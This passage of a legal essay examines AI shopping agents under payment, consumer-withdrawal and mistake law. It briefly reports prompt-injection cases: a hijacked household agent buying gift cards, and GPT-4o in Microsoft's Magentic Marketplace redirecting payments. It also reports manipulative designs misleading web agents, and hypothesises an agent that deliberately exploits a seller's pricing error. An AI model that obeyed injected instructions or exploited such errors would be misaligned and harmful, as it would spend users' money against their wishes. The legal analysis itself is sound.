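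Banks are less confident than this suggests. Lande (2026), writing for a law firm, warns that purchases by AI agents could greatly increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that it is unclear "at best" whether the exclusion covers AI agents, and notes that the bank must prove a payment was authorised. Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

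The bankers' worry is most realistic when an agent is hijacked. If a stranger's hidden instructions make the household agent buy a gift card, the stranger has arguably initiated the payment without authority and without benefit to the user, who never gave the stranger the payment card. A bank would answer that the stranger never had the card and that the user's own software made the payment.

*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause in the bank's new terms under which an AI agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The clause has little legal effect on consumer accounts, because Regulation E doesn't let a bank use an agreement to increase a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, and the bank doesn't need the clause if the law already treats the transfer as authorised. The clause may still discourage customers from complaining,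 and it matters more for business accounts, which Regulation E doesn't cover.

California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four other banks, among the largest in the US, turn away agents that log in with a customer's details. But an agent with a stored card number doesn't need to log in to the bank.

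The most valuable notice for the user is therefore the call that withdraws the agent's permission. After making it, the user has a good argument that any further payments are unauthorised. At one purchase a minute, each hour's delay in calling costs 1,200 dollars.

### Credit cards and European payments

US credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has no two-day deadline. The cardholder is liable for at most 50 dollars of unauthorised use that occurs before they notify the issuer. Card networks often waive even that amount, but only for unauthorised payments. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which is a wider test than Regulation E's. A shop that sees a valid card in an account the user connected could easily believe that the agent had permission.

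Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), the test is whether the payer consented to the payment in the form agreed with the bank. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 use the same test.

| Rules | Time to report | Usual limit on the customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| US debit cards (Regulation E) | two business days, then 60 days from the statement | 50 dollars, then 500, then none for later transfers |
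| US credit cards (Regulation Z) | no fixed limit | 50 dollars |
| EU | without undue delay, at most 13 months | 50 euros |
| UK | without undue delay, at most 13 months | 35 pounds |

In the EU and the UK, a customer who acts fraudulently or with gross negligence bears the whole loss. Otherwise the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The 13 months allowed for reporting are only an outer limit. In *Veracash* (2025), a customer reported weeks of daily withdrawals made with a card that the customer said had never arrived. The EU's Court of Justice held that a customer who delays reporting can lose a refund even within the 13 months. If a thief used the card, however, the customer loses the refund only if the delay was deliberate or grossly negligent, and only for the payments reported late in that way. This rule suits a running loss better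 than a fixed number of days, because the court can consider what the customer knew by the time of each payment.

European law has no exclusion worded like the American one for people who were given the card. But customers must keep their security credentials safe, and a bank could call handing a password to an unlicensed AI company gross negligence. Banks must usually also check two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tell the payer the amount and the recipient. Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments* describes ways to do this once, in advance. A bank could issue a token for the agent to use later, or the customer could list trusted shops. Those methods make a court more likely to find that the user consented to a later purchase they never saw.

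The customer also has eight weeks to ask for a refund if the authorisation didn't state an exact amount and a payment made through the seller is higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. This right could cover a 450-euro charge under a general permission to pay a shop, but it wouldn't cover 2,880 purchases of 20 euros each if the customer had approved that price. Pinsent Masons notes that there is no guidance yet on who bears the loss when an agent orders too much or misreads an instruction. Chargeflow lists a consultation by HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, on agentic payments.

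### Shorter deadlines that software could meet

If software can check every payment against the user's instructions within seconds, a deadline of two days or 60 days looks generous. A 15-minute deadline would give users a reason to monitor their agents and could let sellers stop wrong orders before they ship. Banks would also have fewer old disputes to reconstruct. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that dispute systems built for small numbers of human purchases may not handle the volume that agents could produce.

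Businesses can agree to short deadlines with each other, because the UCC lets parties set their own time for a notice unless it is manifestly unreasonable. The distributor could agree that its system must object to a wrong price within one second of the supplier's confirmation, since comparing two numbers takes far less time than that. One second would be far too short for an objection to damp paper, which has to be inspected first.

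Consumers would fare worse. A user who was asleep for the 15 minutes would lose the right to a refund before knowing anything had happened. The user's agent is poorly placed to report the mistake, because it is often the one that made it. An agent that misreads "two boxes" as "200 boxes" may well misread it again when it checks the order. A second program from another company might catch the error, but people shouldn't have to buy one to keep rights they already have.

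The law can instead separate stopping the payments from claiming the money back. Stopping has to be fast, and banks and sellers have the software for it. If a bank paused an agent after ten identical purchases in a row, the loss in the example would be 200 dollars, and the user could still have 60 days to complain. Regulation E already treats a bank as notified once it becomes aware of circumstances that suggest an unauthorised transfer, even if the customer hasn't called. A court could apply this rule to alerts from the bank's fraud software, but only if the payments count as unauthorised.

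AI companies could stop payments too. Pinsent Masons recommends "kill-switches" that suspend an agent at once, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes providers that use alerts and purchase limits. A limit is more reliable than an alert, because an alert sent at night has no effect until someone reads it.

Fast checks will still miss many errors. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The bank's software can detect an agent buying something every minute, but it can't detect that a single 40-dollar kettle is the wrong one. The user will discover that mistake only when the box arrives, so errors of this kind need the longer deadline.

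## Cooling-off periods and rights to withdraw

A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel a purchase without proving that anything went wrong. US federal law grants one to a small group of buyers, while EU law grants one to most people who shop online. A distributor whose AI agent buys wholesale gets none under either system, because both protect only consumers.

### Three business days in the United States

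The US Federal Trade Commission adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972 to deal with door-to-door selling. The rule applies when a seller personally solicits a sale and the buyer agrees to it away from the seller's usual place of business. It covers sales of at least $25 at the buyer's home, or at least $130 at places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds.

The buyer may cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. Saturdays count as business days but Sundays and federal holidays don't, so someone who signs on a Friday usually has until midnight on Tuesday. The seller must give the buyer two copies of a cancellation form and, if the buyer cancels, refund them within ten business days.

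The rule excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and the agency's guidance also excludes sales made entirely online. An American user of the household agent therefore depends on the shop's returns policy and any rights under state law.

### Fourteen days in the European Union

The EU's 14-day period comes from the Consumer Rights Directive and covers most contracts made at a distance. For goods, the period starts when the consumer, or someone the consumer named, takes possession of them. If the items in one order arrive separately, it starts when that person receives the last item. For services and downloads, it starts when the parties make the contract.

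The withdrawal period starts the day after delivery, so if the household agent's coffee machine arrives on Monday 7 December 2026, the user can withdraw until the end of Monday 21 December. The user only has to send the withdrawal by then, much as under the mailbox rule. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of learning of the withdrawal, but can hold the money until the goods or proof of posting arrive. The user pays the return postage unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to mention the cost.

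If the seller doesn't tell the consumer about the right to withdraw, the period lasts another 12 months, in this case until 21 December 2027. If the seller supplies the information late, say on 1 March 2027, the consumer has 14 days from that date.

AI agents could make this penalty more common. Suppose a shop sends its withdrawal terms only as data to the agent, which never passes them on. The directive requires the seller to inform the consumer, so a court that didn't treat informing the agent as informing the consumer would give the user the extra year to withdraw. The shop can reduce this risk by repeating the terms in the confirmation e-mail, which it has to send anyway.

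The right has many exceptions, including made-to-order goods, food that spoils quickly, newspapers, and hotel rooms and event tickets for fixed dates. Consumers also can't return sealed hygiene products once they open them, but the EU's Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. In *slewo* (2019), it held that a buyer who had removed the protective film from a mattress could still return it, since the seller could clean and resell it.

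### Pressure, impulse and inspection

A salesperson in someone's living room can wear down a buyer who would have walked out of a shop, and a cooling-off period gives the buyer a few days to reconsider without that pressure. People also buy on impulse without a salesperson, perhaps late at night with a saved card, and regret it by morning. Even a calm online shopper can't handle the goods before paying, so a right to return them replaces the inspection a shop would have allowed.

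Horst Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), defends a mandatory right for doorstep sales, where the seller may have distorted what the buyer wants. For distance sales, he would let consumers choose whether to buy with or without a withdrawal right. Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner, in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011), concentrate on inspection and describe a trade-off between what the buyer learns from having the goods and the value the goods lose in the meantime. A coat loses little value if the buyer tries it on for five minutes, but a good deal more if the buyer wears it to a wedding.

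Under EU law, the right to withdraw doesn't depend on which of these reasons applies to a particular buyer. In a case about tradespeople (C-381/25), the Court of Justice held that a customer who had received an offer beforehand could still have the right to withdraw from a contract made away from business premises, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *EuGH* (2026). Having time to think before signing didn't alone remove the right.

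Buyers seem to rarely use their right to cancel doorstep sales. Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses for a 2014 article on cooling-off notices and found that few of their customers cancelled. Three days may be too short for people who have just talked themselves into a purchase and don't want to admit a mistake.

Online returns are far more common. Researchers at the University of Bamberg estimated that German shoppers sent back about one parcel in six in 2018, at an average cost to the seller of about 19.50 euros. The National Retail Federation expected American shoppers, who have no general federal right to withdraw, to return 19.3 per cent of online sales in 2025. These figures include faulty goods and returns under shops' own policies, so they are weak evidence of how often people rely on the law. But they support Eidenmüller's point that many online sellers would take goods back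 without a mandatory rule.

### Which reasons still apply to an AI agent

Inspecting goods matters as much when an agent buys them as when the user does. A household agent can read every review of a coffee machine without learning how loud it will sound in the user's kitchen. It might even choose worse than the user would, because it has to guess the user's taste.

The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) would keep the right to withdraw for consumers who use AI agents. EU law protects consumers regardless of their knowledge or bargaining skill, and the institute sees no reason to treat consumers with capable software differently.

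People can still buy on impulse through an agent. Someone who types "get me a drum kit" at two in the morning no longer has to compare models or find a card, steps that used to stop some bad purchases. The agent places the order before the impulse passes. A right to withdraw still lets the user undo the purchase in the morning. The agent could also hold such an order overnight, so the user could cancel before anything ships, at no cost to the seller.

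The effect of sales pressure is harder to assess. Busch thinks agents may resist countdown timers and low-stock warnings, but calls this benefit plausible but unproven. The best-known evidence comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market that Microsoft Research built with Arizona State University. In it, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents over restaurant meals and home improvements. Each customer agent received a request, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of their proposals. The researchers had set what each customer wanted and what it was worth, so they could measure how well each agent bought.

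All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced total customer welfare (the value of the purchases minus their price) from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5, and from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers also had some businesses use fake credentials, false claims of popularity and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but hidden instructions could make GPT-4o send its payments to the manipulator. So at least some agents can resist ordinary sales pressure and still buy too hastily.

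All of these models are more than a year old, and the customers were invented. However, *DECEPTICON* (December 2025), a slightly later test, suggests that the problem may not disappear as models improve. It gave web agents 700 tasks on pages with manipulative designs, which steered them to the wrong result in more than 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent for people. Larger models were more susceptible.

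A cooling-off period does little to correct an agent's preference for the first offer. A user who receives a decent lamp for 60 euros has no reason to suspect that a better one was available for 50. The agent could keep searching after ordering and withdraw if it finds something better, but the seller would then bear the cost of an order the agent placed too soon.

### Five lamps from five shops

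Suppose the user wants a reading lamp, and the agent finds five at 60 euros each in five shops with free returns. Photographs don't show which lamp will suit the room. Say each could turn out to be worth anything from 60 to 110 euros to the user, with every amount equally likely. The agent orders all five, which uses up its 300-euro budget exactly, and the user keeps the best and returns four. If the agent orders n lamps, the best of them is worth on average:

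60 + 50 × n ÷ (n + 1) euros

| Lamps ordered | Average value of the best | Gain from the last lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.00 euros | – |
| 2 | 93.33 euros | 8.33 euros |
| 3 | 97.50 euros | 4.17 euros |
| 4 | 100.00 euros | 2.50 euros |
| 5 | 101.67 euros | 1.67 euros |

Ordering five lamps instead of one is worth 16.67 euros to the user. If each return costs the shop 20 euros, close to the Bamberg average, the four returns cost the shops 80 euros. Each of these four shops has in effect given the user a free option, a right to buy at a fixed price after seeing the lamp. The shops will try to recover this cost through higher prices, so customers who order one lamp and keep it will pay for the returns of those who order five.

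If return postage costs the user 5 euros per lamp, a second lamp is still worth ordering but a third isn't. If the user had to pay the full 20 euros for each return, the agent would order only one lamp, which is also the cheapest outcome for everyone combined.

People already order shoes in three sizes and return the ones that don't fit. Most don't shop this way for everything because comparing shops, filling in forms and chasing refunds is a bother. An agent can do all of that, but somebody still has to tape up the boxes and carry them to the post office. For many households, that work probably outweighs the few euros' benefit of having an extra lamp to choose from.

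Falling prices are easier to exploit, because consumers can also withdraw before the goods arrive. If a lamp takes four days to arrive, the agent has about 18 days to watch the price, and it can cancel and reorder whenever the price drops. If it cancels during the first four days, the user may have nothing to send back. Contract law does little to prevent this. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a buyer who had found the same mattresses cheaper elsewhere, asked the seller for the difference and withdrew when the seller refused. The court found no abuse, because the buyer needed no reason to withdraw.

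The directive excludes goods and services whose price depends on financial markets outside the seller's control, since buyers could otherwise speculate at the seller's expense. This exception is narrow too, and the same German court held in 2015 that its German equivalent didn't cover a household's heating oil.

So far, scruples have probably also discouraged buyers from abusing rights to withdraw. In an experiment by Georg Borges and Bernd Irlenbusch (2007), buyers were less likely to exploit such a right when sellers granted it voluntarily than when the law imposed it. An agent instructed only to save money would have no reason to hold back in either case.

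Retail-News' *Händlerbund fordert 7-Tage-Widerrufsfrist im Onlinehandel* (2026) reports that the Händlerbund, a German traders' association, wants to shorten the withdrawal period from 14 days to seven. It is also asking for flat-rate compensation for lost value and new rules on delivery refunds and on who bears the risk of a return. A shorter period would barely restrict agents, which can file a withdrawal within an hour of delivery, but a person who is ill or away for a week would lose the right.

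A flat charge would work better against orders of this kind. With 10 euros for lost value and 5 euros for postage, returning the second lamp would cost the buyer more than they gain by ordering it. But the charge would also fall on someone who ordered one lamp in good faith and found it too bright. Lawmakers could exempt the first return in each product category, though shops would then need to know what the user had bought elsewhere, which few people would want to tell them.

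### Services that end before anyone can reconsider

The seller of a service or digital content may have finished supplying it before the user knows about the purchase. The right to withdraw from a paid service ends once the seller has fully performed it, if the consumer expressly agreed to an early start and acknowledged that the right would be lost. For paid digital content, the right ends when supply begins, under similar conditions.

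Suppose the household agent pays 15 euros for a computer-generated redesign of the living room, which arrives four seconds later. To get it immediately, the agent ticked a box giving up the right to withdraw. Like the label on the payment button, the box can't make a user hesitate if the user isn't there. The right to withdraw ends after four seconds instead of 14 days, and the agent could buy 20 such designs before it reached its budget, without being able to return any of them.

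The seller also takes a risk. If a court decided that only a person can give express consent, the user could keep the design and ask for the money back. In a 2023 case about electrical work in a house (C-97/22), the customer withdrew after the work was finished. The Court of Justice held that the customer owed nothing because the firm had never informed him of his right to withdraw, even though he could not return the new wiring. A seller of instant services therefore has good reason to ask the user, and not just the agent, to give up that right.

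Subscriptions have the opposite problem, because the period starts too early. If the agent signs up for a 30-euro monthly cleaning service on the day its user leaves for a three-week holiday, the 14 days can expire before the user hears of it. With goods, the user would at least find a parcel on the doorstep. The agent's provider could solve this by notifying the user of every new subscription immediately and repeating the message until the user opens it.

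Under the directive, a consumer who asked for a service to start early and then withdraws in time must still pay for the part they received. Ten days of a 30-day subscription at 30 euros would cost 10 euros. This limits strategic use much better than the rules on goods do, because the amount owed rises with each day of use.

### From a withdrawal button to a withdrawal API

Since 19 June 2026, article 11a of the Consumer Rights Directive has required sellers to provide an online withdrawal function for contracts made through a website or app. The function must carry the words "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and must be easy for consumers to find throughout the withdrawal period.

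*Right of withdrawal online, the mandatory button arrives* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how consumers withdraw online in two steps: they enter a name, the order details and a contact address, then confirm with a second click. The seller must promptly send an acknowledgement that records the content, date and time of the withdrawal. *Online-Verträge können künftig einfacher widerrufen werden* (News.at, 2026) explains that sellers previously often hid the option in small print or made customers contact them.

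*Einkauf im Internet* (Moechel, 2026) reports that Austria planned to implement the rule only by the end of the year. In Germany the duty applied from June, but almost one shop in three had no withdrawal button in a survey reported in *Widerrufsbutton?* (Halm, 2026).

An agent that browses web pages can use the button about as well as a person, and the prescribed wording makes it easy to find. The second click protects people from withdrawing by accident, but not when the same program makes both clicks within a second. For agents that never load the page, Busch suggests supplementing the button with a "withdrawal API", an interface through which software could withdraw directly.

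Such an interface could be simple. The agent would send the order number and the address for the acknowledgement, and the shop would return a time-stamped receipt. If the receipt got lost, the agent could safely resend the request, because an order can only be cancelled once.

Deciding who may use the withdrawal function is harder. Article 11a requires a name and the details of the contract, which anyone who has seen the order confirmation knows. A prankster can cancel one order at a time this way, but a program with a stolen list of orders could cancel thousands. A mistaken withdrawal can also do more damage than a mistaken order. The user can usually withdraw from an unwanted purchase, but if a faulty agent cancels an order for the last coffee machine at a sale price, the shop doesn't have to sell it again on the same terms.

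One solution is for the shop to issue a secret code with each order, which the user can give to an agent and later revoke. The agent that bought the goods would normally receive the code, but the user should be able to give it to a different agent, since the first agent's provider may earn a commission on the sale and have little interest in reversing it. Sellers will be tempted to demand more proof, or to accept only agents they have approved. The European Law Institute argues that sellers shouldn't obstruct consumers' software without good reason, and preventing fraud is a good reason only if the check is no stricter than the one at purchase.

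Sellers may also use AI agents. Bird & Bird's *Agentic AI as Customer Support 2.0 and Sales Expert* warns that a shop's agent could tell a customer that the 14-day withdrawal period has expired when it hasn't, or grant refunds that the shop doesn't owe. Wrongly telling a customer that the period has expired doesn't end the right to withdraw, but a customer whose own agent accepts the answer may never learn that they still had it. An interface that calculated the deadline from the delivery record would be more reliable than an exchange between two chatbots.

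### The November 2026 simplification proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a directive to simplify consumer protection rules, COM(2026) 1110, together with the *Digital Fairness Act*. The directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers cookies, among other things. The explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* describes the changes to the Consumer Rights Directive as "targeted amendments" that would reduce traders' administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection online.

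The right to withdraw was already under discussion. In its 2024 review of consumer law, the Commission noted how complicated the 14-day right is for digital products, according to Inside Privacy's *Help Shape the New EU Consumer Protection Law*. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reported that the Commission was considering "rebalancing" the right for audio and video streaming subscriptions. The problem behind this idea is real, because a household agent could subscribe to a service, let its user watch one series, withdraw on the thirteenth day and then do the same with a competitor, all without having to send anything back.

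The 14-day withdrawal period for ordinary goods appears to be safe for now. The Händlerbund was still asking for seven days in December, three weeks after the Commission published its package. It would have had little reason to ask if the proposal already shortened the period.

The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the package, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Even after they agree, a directive takes effect only through national law. The EU adopted the withdrawal button requirement in November 2023, and shops had until June 2026 to comply. If a withdrawal API took as long, agents would have to use a button designed for people for at least another two and a half years.

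## Mistakes made faster than anyone can notice

A distributor has no right to withdraw from a purchase just because it regrets it. If its wholesale agent buys paper at an absurd price, the distributor needs another ground for undoing the contract, usually unilateral mistake. Whether a claim of mistake succeeds normally depends on what the other party knew when the contract was made, but when two automated systems make the contract, nobody at either firm is watching at that moment.

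### What the other party knew

In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats from a farmer after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new oats and he wanted old ones. The English judges reasoned that the mistake would excuse the trainer only if the farmer knew the trainer thought he was being promised old oats. It wasn't enough for the farmer to know that the trainer was wrong about the oats' age. The mistake must therefore concern a term of the contract, not just a fact that led someone to agree to it.

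The distinction between mistakes about a contract's terms and other mistakes can be harsh. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled a claim for late unloading after using the wrong date in its calculation. The other side noticed, said nothing and kept the benefit of the settlement, because the date was not a term of the settlement.

Pricing errors are the standard example of a mistake about a contract term. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The negotiations and the custom of the trade had both used prices per piece, so the buyer must have realised the mistake, and the sellers did not have to deliver. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), six people in Singapore ordered over 1,600 laser printers from a website at 66 Singapore dollars each instead of 3,854. They lost because the court found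 that each of them knew the price was wrong.

Whether the buyer knows of a mistake matters because contract law holds people to their outward conduct to protect those who rely on it. A buyer who knows that a price is a mistake isn't relying on it as a genuine offer, but one who learns of the mistake a week later may already have resold the goods in good faith.

At common law, English and Singaporean courts treat a contract as void, as if it had never existed, only if one party actually knew of the other's mistake. Shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as knowing. Singapore's courts can also use equity, a more flexible body of rules, if that party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning valid until someone sets it aside, and the court can protect third parties who have bought the goods in the meantime.

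American law is more generous. Stern and Greenwood apply the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* to an AI agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a user with a conference in Paris, Texas. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material effect, and the user must not bear the risk of it. The hotel must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. In one version, the agent leaves the French hotel a note mentioning the conference in Texas. A receptionist would see the problem at once, but a booking system may store the note without anyone reading it. It is also unclear whether people accept the risk of such errors by using agents known to make them.

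### Thirteen trades around midnight

The leading case on mistakes in contracts made by machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades on it, which give buyers and sellers orders to trade against. Its Quoter Program priced these orders by copying prices from other exchanges.

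On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no warning because such alerts were turned off.

Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran out. Around midnight on 19 April, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

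The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed this "deep price" so that the software would always have a price to use. He first chose a much higher figure, then 50, then 10.

The two systems made 13 trades at or slightly below 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, normally worth about 12.4 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar Trading Capital, paid about 3,000 bitcoin, although it owned only 13.5.

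At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that users hadn't had enough notice of this for it to become part of their contracts. Quoine therefore had to argue that its customers' contracts with B2C2 failed for mistake. It lost at trial, and it lost the appeal by four judges to one.

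### Knowledge in the programmer's mind

Both programs were deterministic, so the majority attributed the reasons for what B2C2's software did to Boonen, who wrote it, and looked at what he knew.

The court also had to decide when Boonen's knowledge counted, since he wrote the code long before the trades and was not watching when they happened. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, had criticised the trial judge's similar approach. They argued that anyone trading by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted. But they also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a future error.

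The majority counted knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed, and required knowledge only of a type of mistake. It asked whether Boonen wrote the deep price knowing, or when he should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He didn't have to foresee a forgotten password. The rule also covers someone who discovers a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it.

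Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had believed his evidence that the deep price was mainly there to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. Boonen thought such trades unlikely and had not considered that the exchange might close borrowers' positions. His e-mail showed only what he knew after the trades.

The majority had a second reason, which could matter more in later cases. The customers believed they would trade near the market price, but the majority regarded this as an assumption that the exchange would work properly, not a mistake about a term. Both sides' trading algorithms had worked as designed and produced the price.

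Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this artificial, because the traders had chosen a method that gave nobody a last look at the terms. The majority's point about certainty is fair, but traders who give up a last look at ordinary prices probably don't also agree to pay 250 times the market rate.

### Lord Mance's dissent

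Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the common-law rule didn't apply, since the algorithms' trades involved no mistake about a term, and relied on equity instead. In his view, the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew of the trades and the state of the market would have thought. He considered that such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, and that Boonen's e-mail showed Boonen had concluded the same.

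Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords," thought the majority's test left out the most useful evidence. In an ordinary case about a mistaken price, a judge compares the price with the market on the day. Under the majority's test, the judge instead has to decide whether a programmer, months earlier, could have imagined any honest reason for such a trade. Boonen could, because he had "unfathomable" market events in mind, though none occurred.

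Quoine had been careless, but Mance did not think this justified a loss of perhaps millions of dollars and an equal windfall for B2C2. He pointed out that the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The better objection to Mance's approach is that a program can resell what it bought before anyone notices the mistake. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance noted that nobody had argued that these sales were a reason to refuse relief, and equity could have protected the outside buyers. In a faster market, though, a program might resell everything within a second, and a court would then have to unwind one trade at an absurd price after a hundred others at normal prices had come to depend on it.

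### A price that nobody chose

Boonen did type the number 10, but suppose a paper supplier uses an AI system that learns its prices by trial and error. When the system tries unusual quotes, a box of paper worth 20 euros occasionally sells for 2,000 at three in the morning, so it starts quoting 2,000 at that hour. The buyers are all faulty programs. Nobody at the supplier chose the price or knows about the pattern.

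Under the majority's test, there is little relevant knowledge to examine here. Engineers at an AI company trained the underlying model, the supplier's staff gave it a goal, and another program may have written the code that connects the two. None of the people involved knew that only mistaken buyers would accept the price. The supplier would keep the profits, although it would probably have lost the contracts if an employee had planned the same strategy.

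The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". But making a program deterministic doesn't remove the difficulty, because a trained model can be set to give the same answer to the same question every time without its designers knowing that answer in advance.

Later knowledge helps a little, because if the supplier's sales report shows boxes selling at 100 times the usual price and a manager lets the system carry on, the manager's knowledge counts from then on. But this gives managers a reason not to read the report, and the rule against deliberately avoiding knowledge applies only to people who already suspect something.

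Mance's test works much better because it depends on the trade and the market, regardless of who or what set the price. Its result is less certain when the price is merely high. A judge who knows what happened afterwards may find a threefold price rise obviously mistaken, even though it looked like a shortage at the time. Mance also left open whether a party would have to give up the trade if it should have recognised the error but would not actually have done so.

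Some AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, which neither opinion had to consider. A log might contain the line "price looks like a data error, order before they fix it". A court could treat that line as evidence of what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same data, without deciding whether software can know anything. Binding users to terms that only their agents have read would be harsh, but if a court used the log this way, the user would lose only a windfall.

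The household agent raises the same problem from the buyer's side. Suppose a shop lists a 400-euro coffee machine at 4 euros, and the agent buys it while its user is asleep. If the shop's system confirms the order, the shop would be bound by that price under a strict test of actual human knowledge, even though a shopper who noticed the mistake could not have enforced the sale. The majority's approach does protect the shop if the user told the agent to search for misplaced decimal points, because that instruction shows that the user already intended to exploit such mistakes before this one occurred.

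### Typing errors and confirmation screens

Legislators dealt with a narrower kind of error in the 1990s. Section 10 of UETA, which Arizona enacted as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, has three steps.

First, the parties may have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one side followed it, and the other would have caught the error by doing the same, the side that complied can avoid the effect of the error. Under the official comments, this covers machine errors as well as human ones. For example, the distributor and its supplier could agree that each system will hold any order above ten times the list price and require a second confirmation. If only the supplier's system skipped this step, the distributor could avoid the order.

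Without such a procedure, the second step protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper types 10 instead of 1 on a site that takes the order immediately. The shopper can undo the order if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must also tell the shop promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The parties can't contract out of this right. A shop can easily prevent such claims by adding a confirmation screen, as the drafters wanted.

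Everything else goes to the third step, which sends the parties back to their contract and the general law, including the law of mistake.

Article 14 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications resembles the second step but applies to trade between businesses. If a distributor's clerk types 5,000 boxes instead of 500 into a supplier's automated system, and the system offers no chance to correct the error, the clerk or the distributor can withdraw the part of the message containing it. To do so, they must notify the supplier as soon as possible after learning of the error and not have received any material benefit from the goods.

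A buyer who withdraws a mistaken quantity can't insist on buying the 500 boxes they meant to order. According to the explanatory note in UNCITRAL's *2005 Electronic Contracts Convention*, the drafters rejected a right to correct errors because it would have raised costs for the operators of automated systems and had no equivalent in paper contracts. Without a quantity, the order may be too vague to form a contract.

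Neither of these rights covers an AI agent's own error. Both apply only when a person makes the mistake while dealing with the other side's machine. If the household agent reads "two boxes" as "200 boxes", no person typed the wrong number. If the wholesale agent overpays a supplier's system, no person is acting on either side.

Stern and Greenwood read UETA more broadly, arguing that users can reverse an AI agent's mistaken purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. That right would be useful, but it is hard to find in the statute, which covers only a person's own error while dealing with a machine that acts for someone else. Under the comments, an error by the electronic agent itself is a system error, which the second step does not cover. Even so, Stern and Greenwood are right that AI companies should let users review purchases before they become final.

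The UN convention protects people who mistype, partly because, according to UNCITRAL's note, it is "almost impossible" to show awareness of a mistake when an automated process is at the other end. The drafters left national courts to decide how to treat messages produced by machines that their users could not reasonably have anticipated.

### Article 8 and an order at 100 times the usual price

UNCITRAL returned to those unexpected messages in its 2024 Model Law. Article 8 makes an exception to the principle that users bear the risk of what their systems do, if two conditions are met:

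- The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The other party then can't rely on the action, for instance to claim that the order created a contract or to sue for the price.

Lord Mance's dissent inspired article 8 of the Model Law, according to UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (2024). Some delegates called the article unworkable and wanted to delete it because it risked upsetting basic principles of contract law. They added that businesses usually settle the matter by contract. Others wanted to keep it with clearer wording, since it is hard to say what anyone expects when two machines deal with each other. The commission kept article 8 but made it optional, so a state can adopt the rest of the Model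 Law without it.

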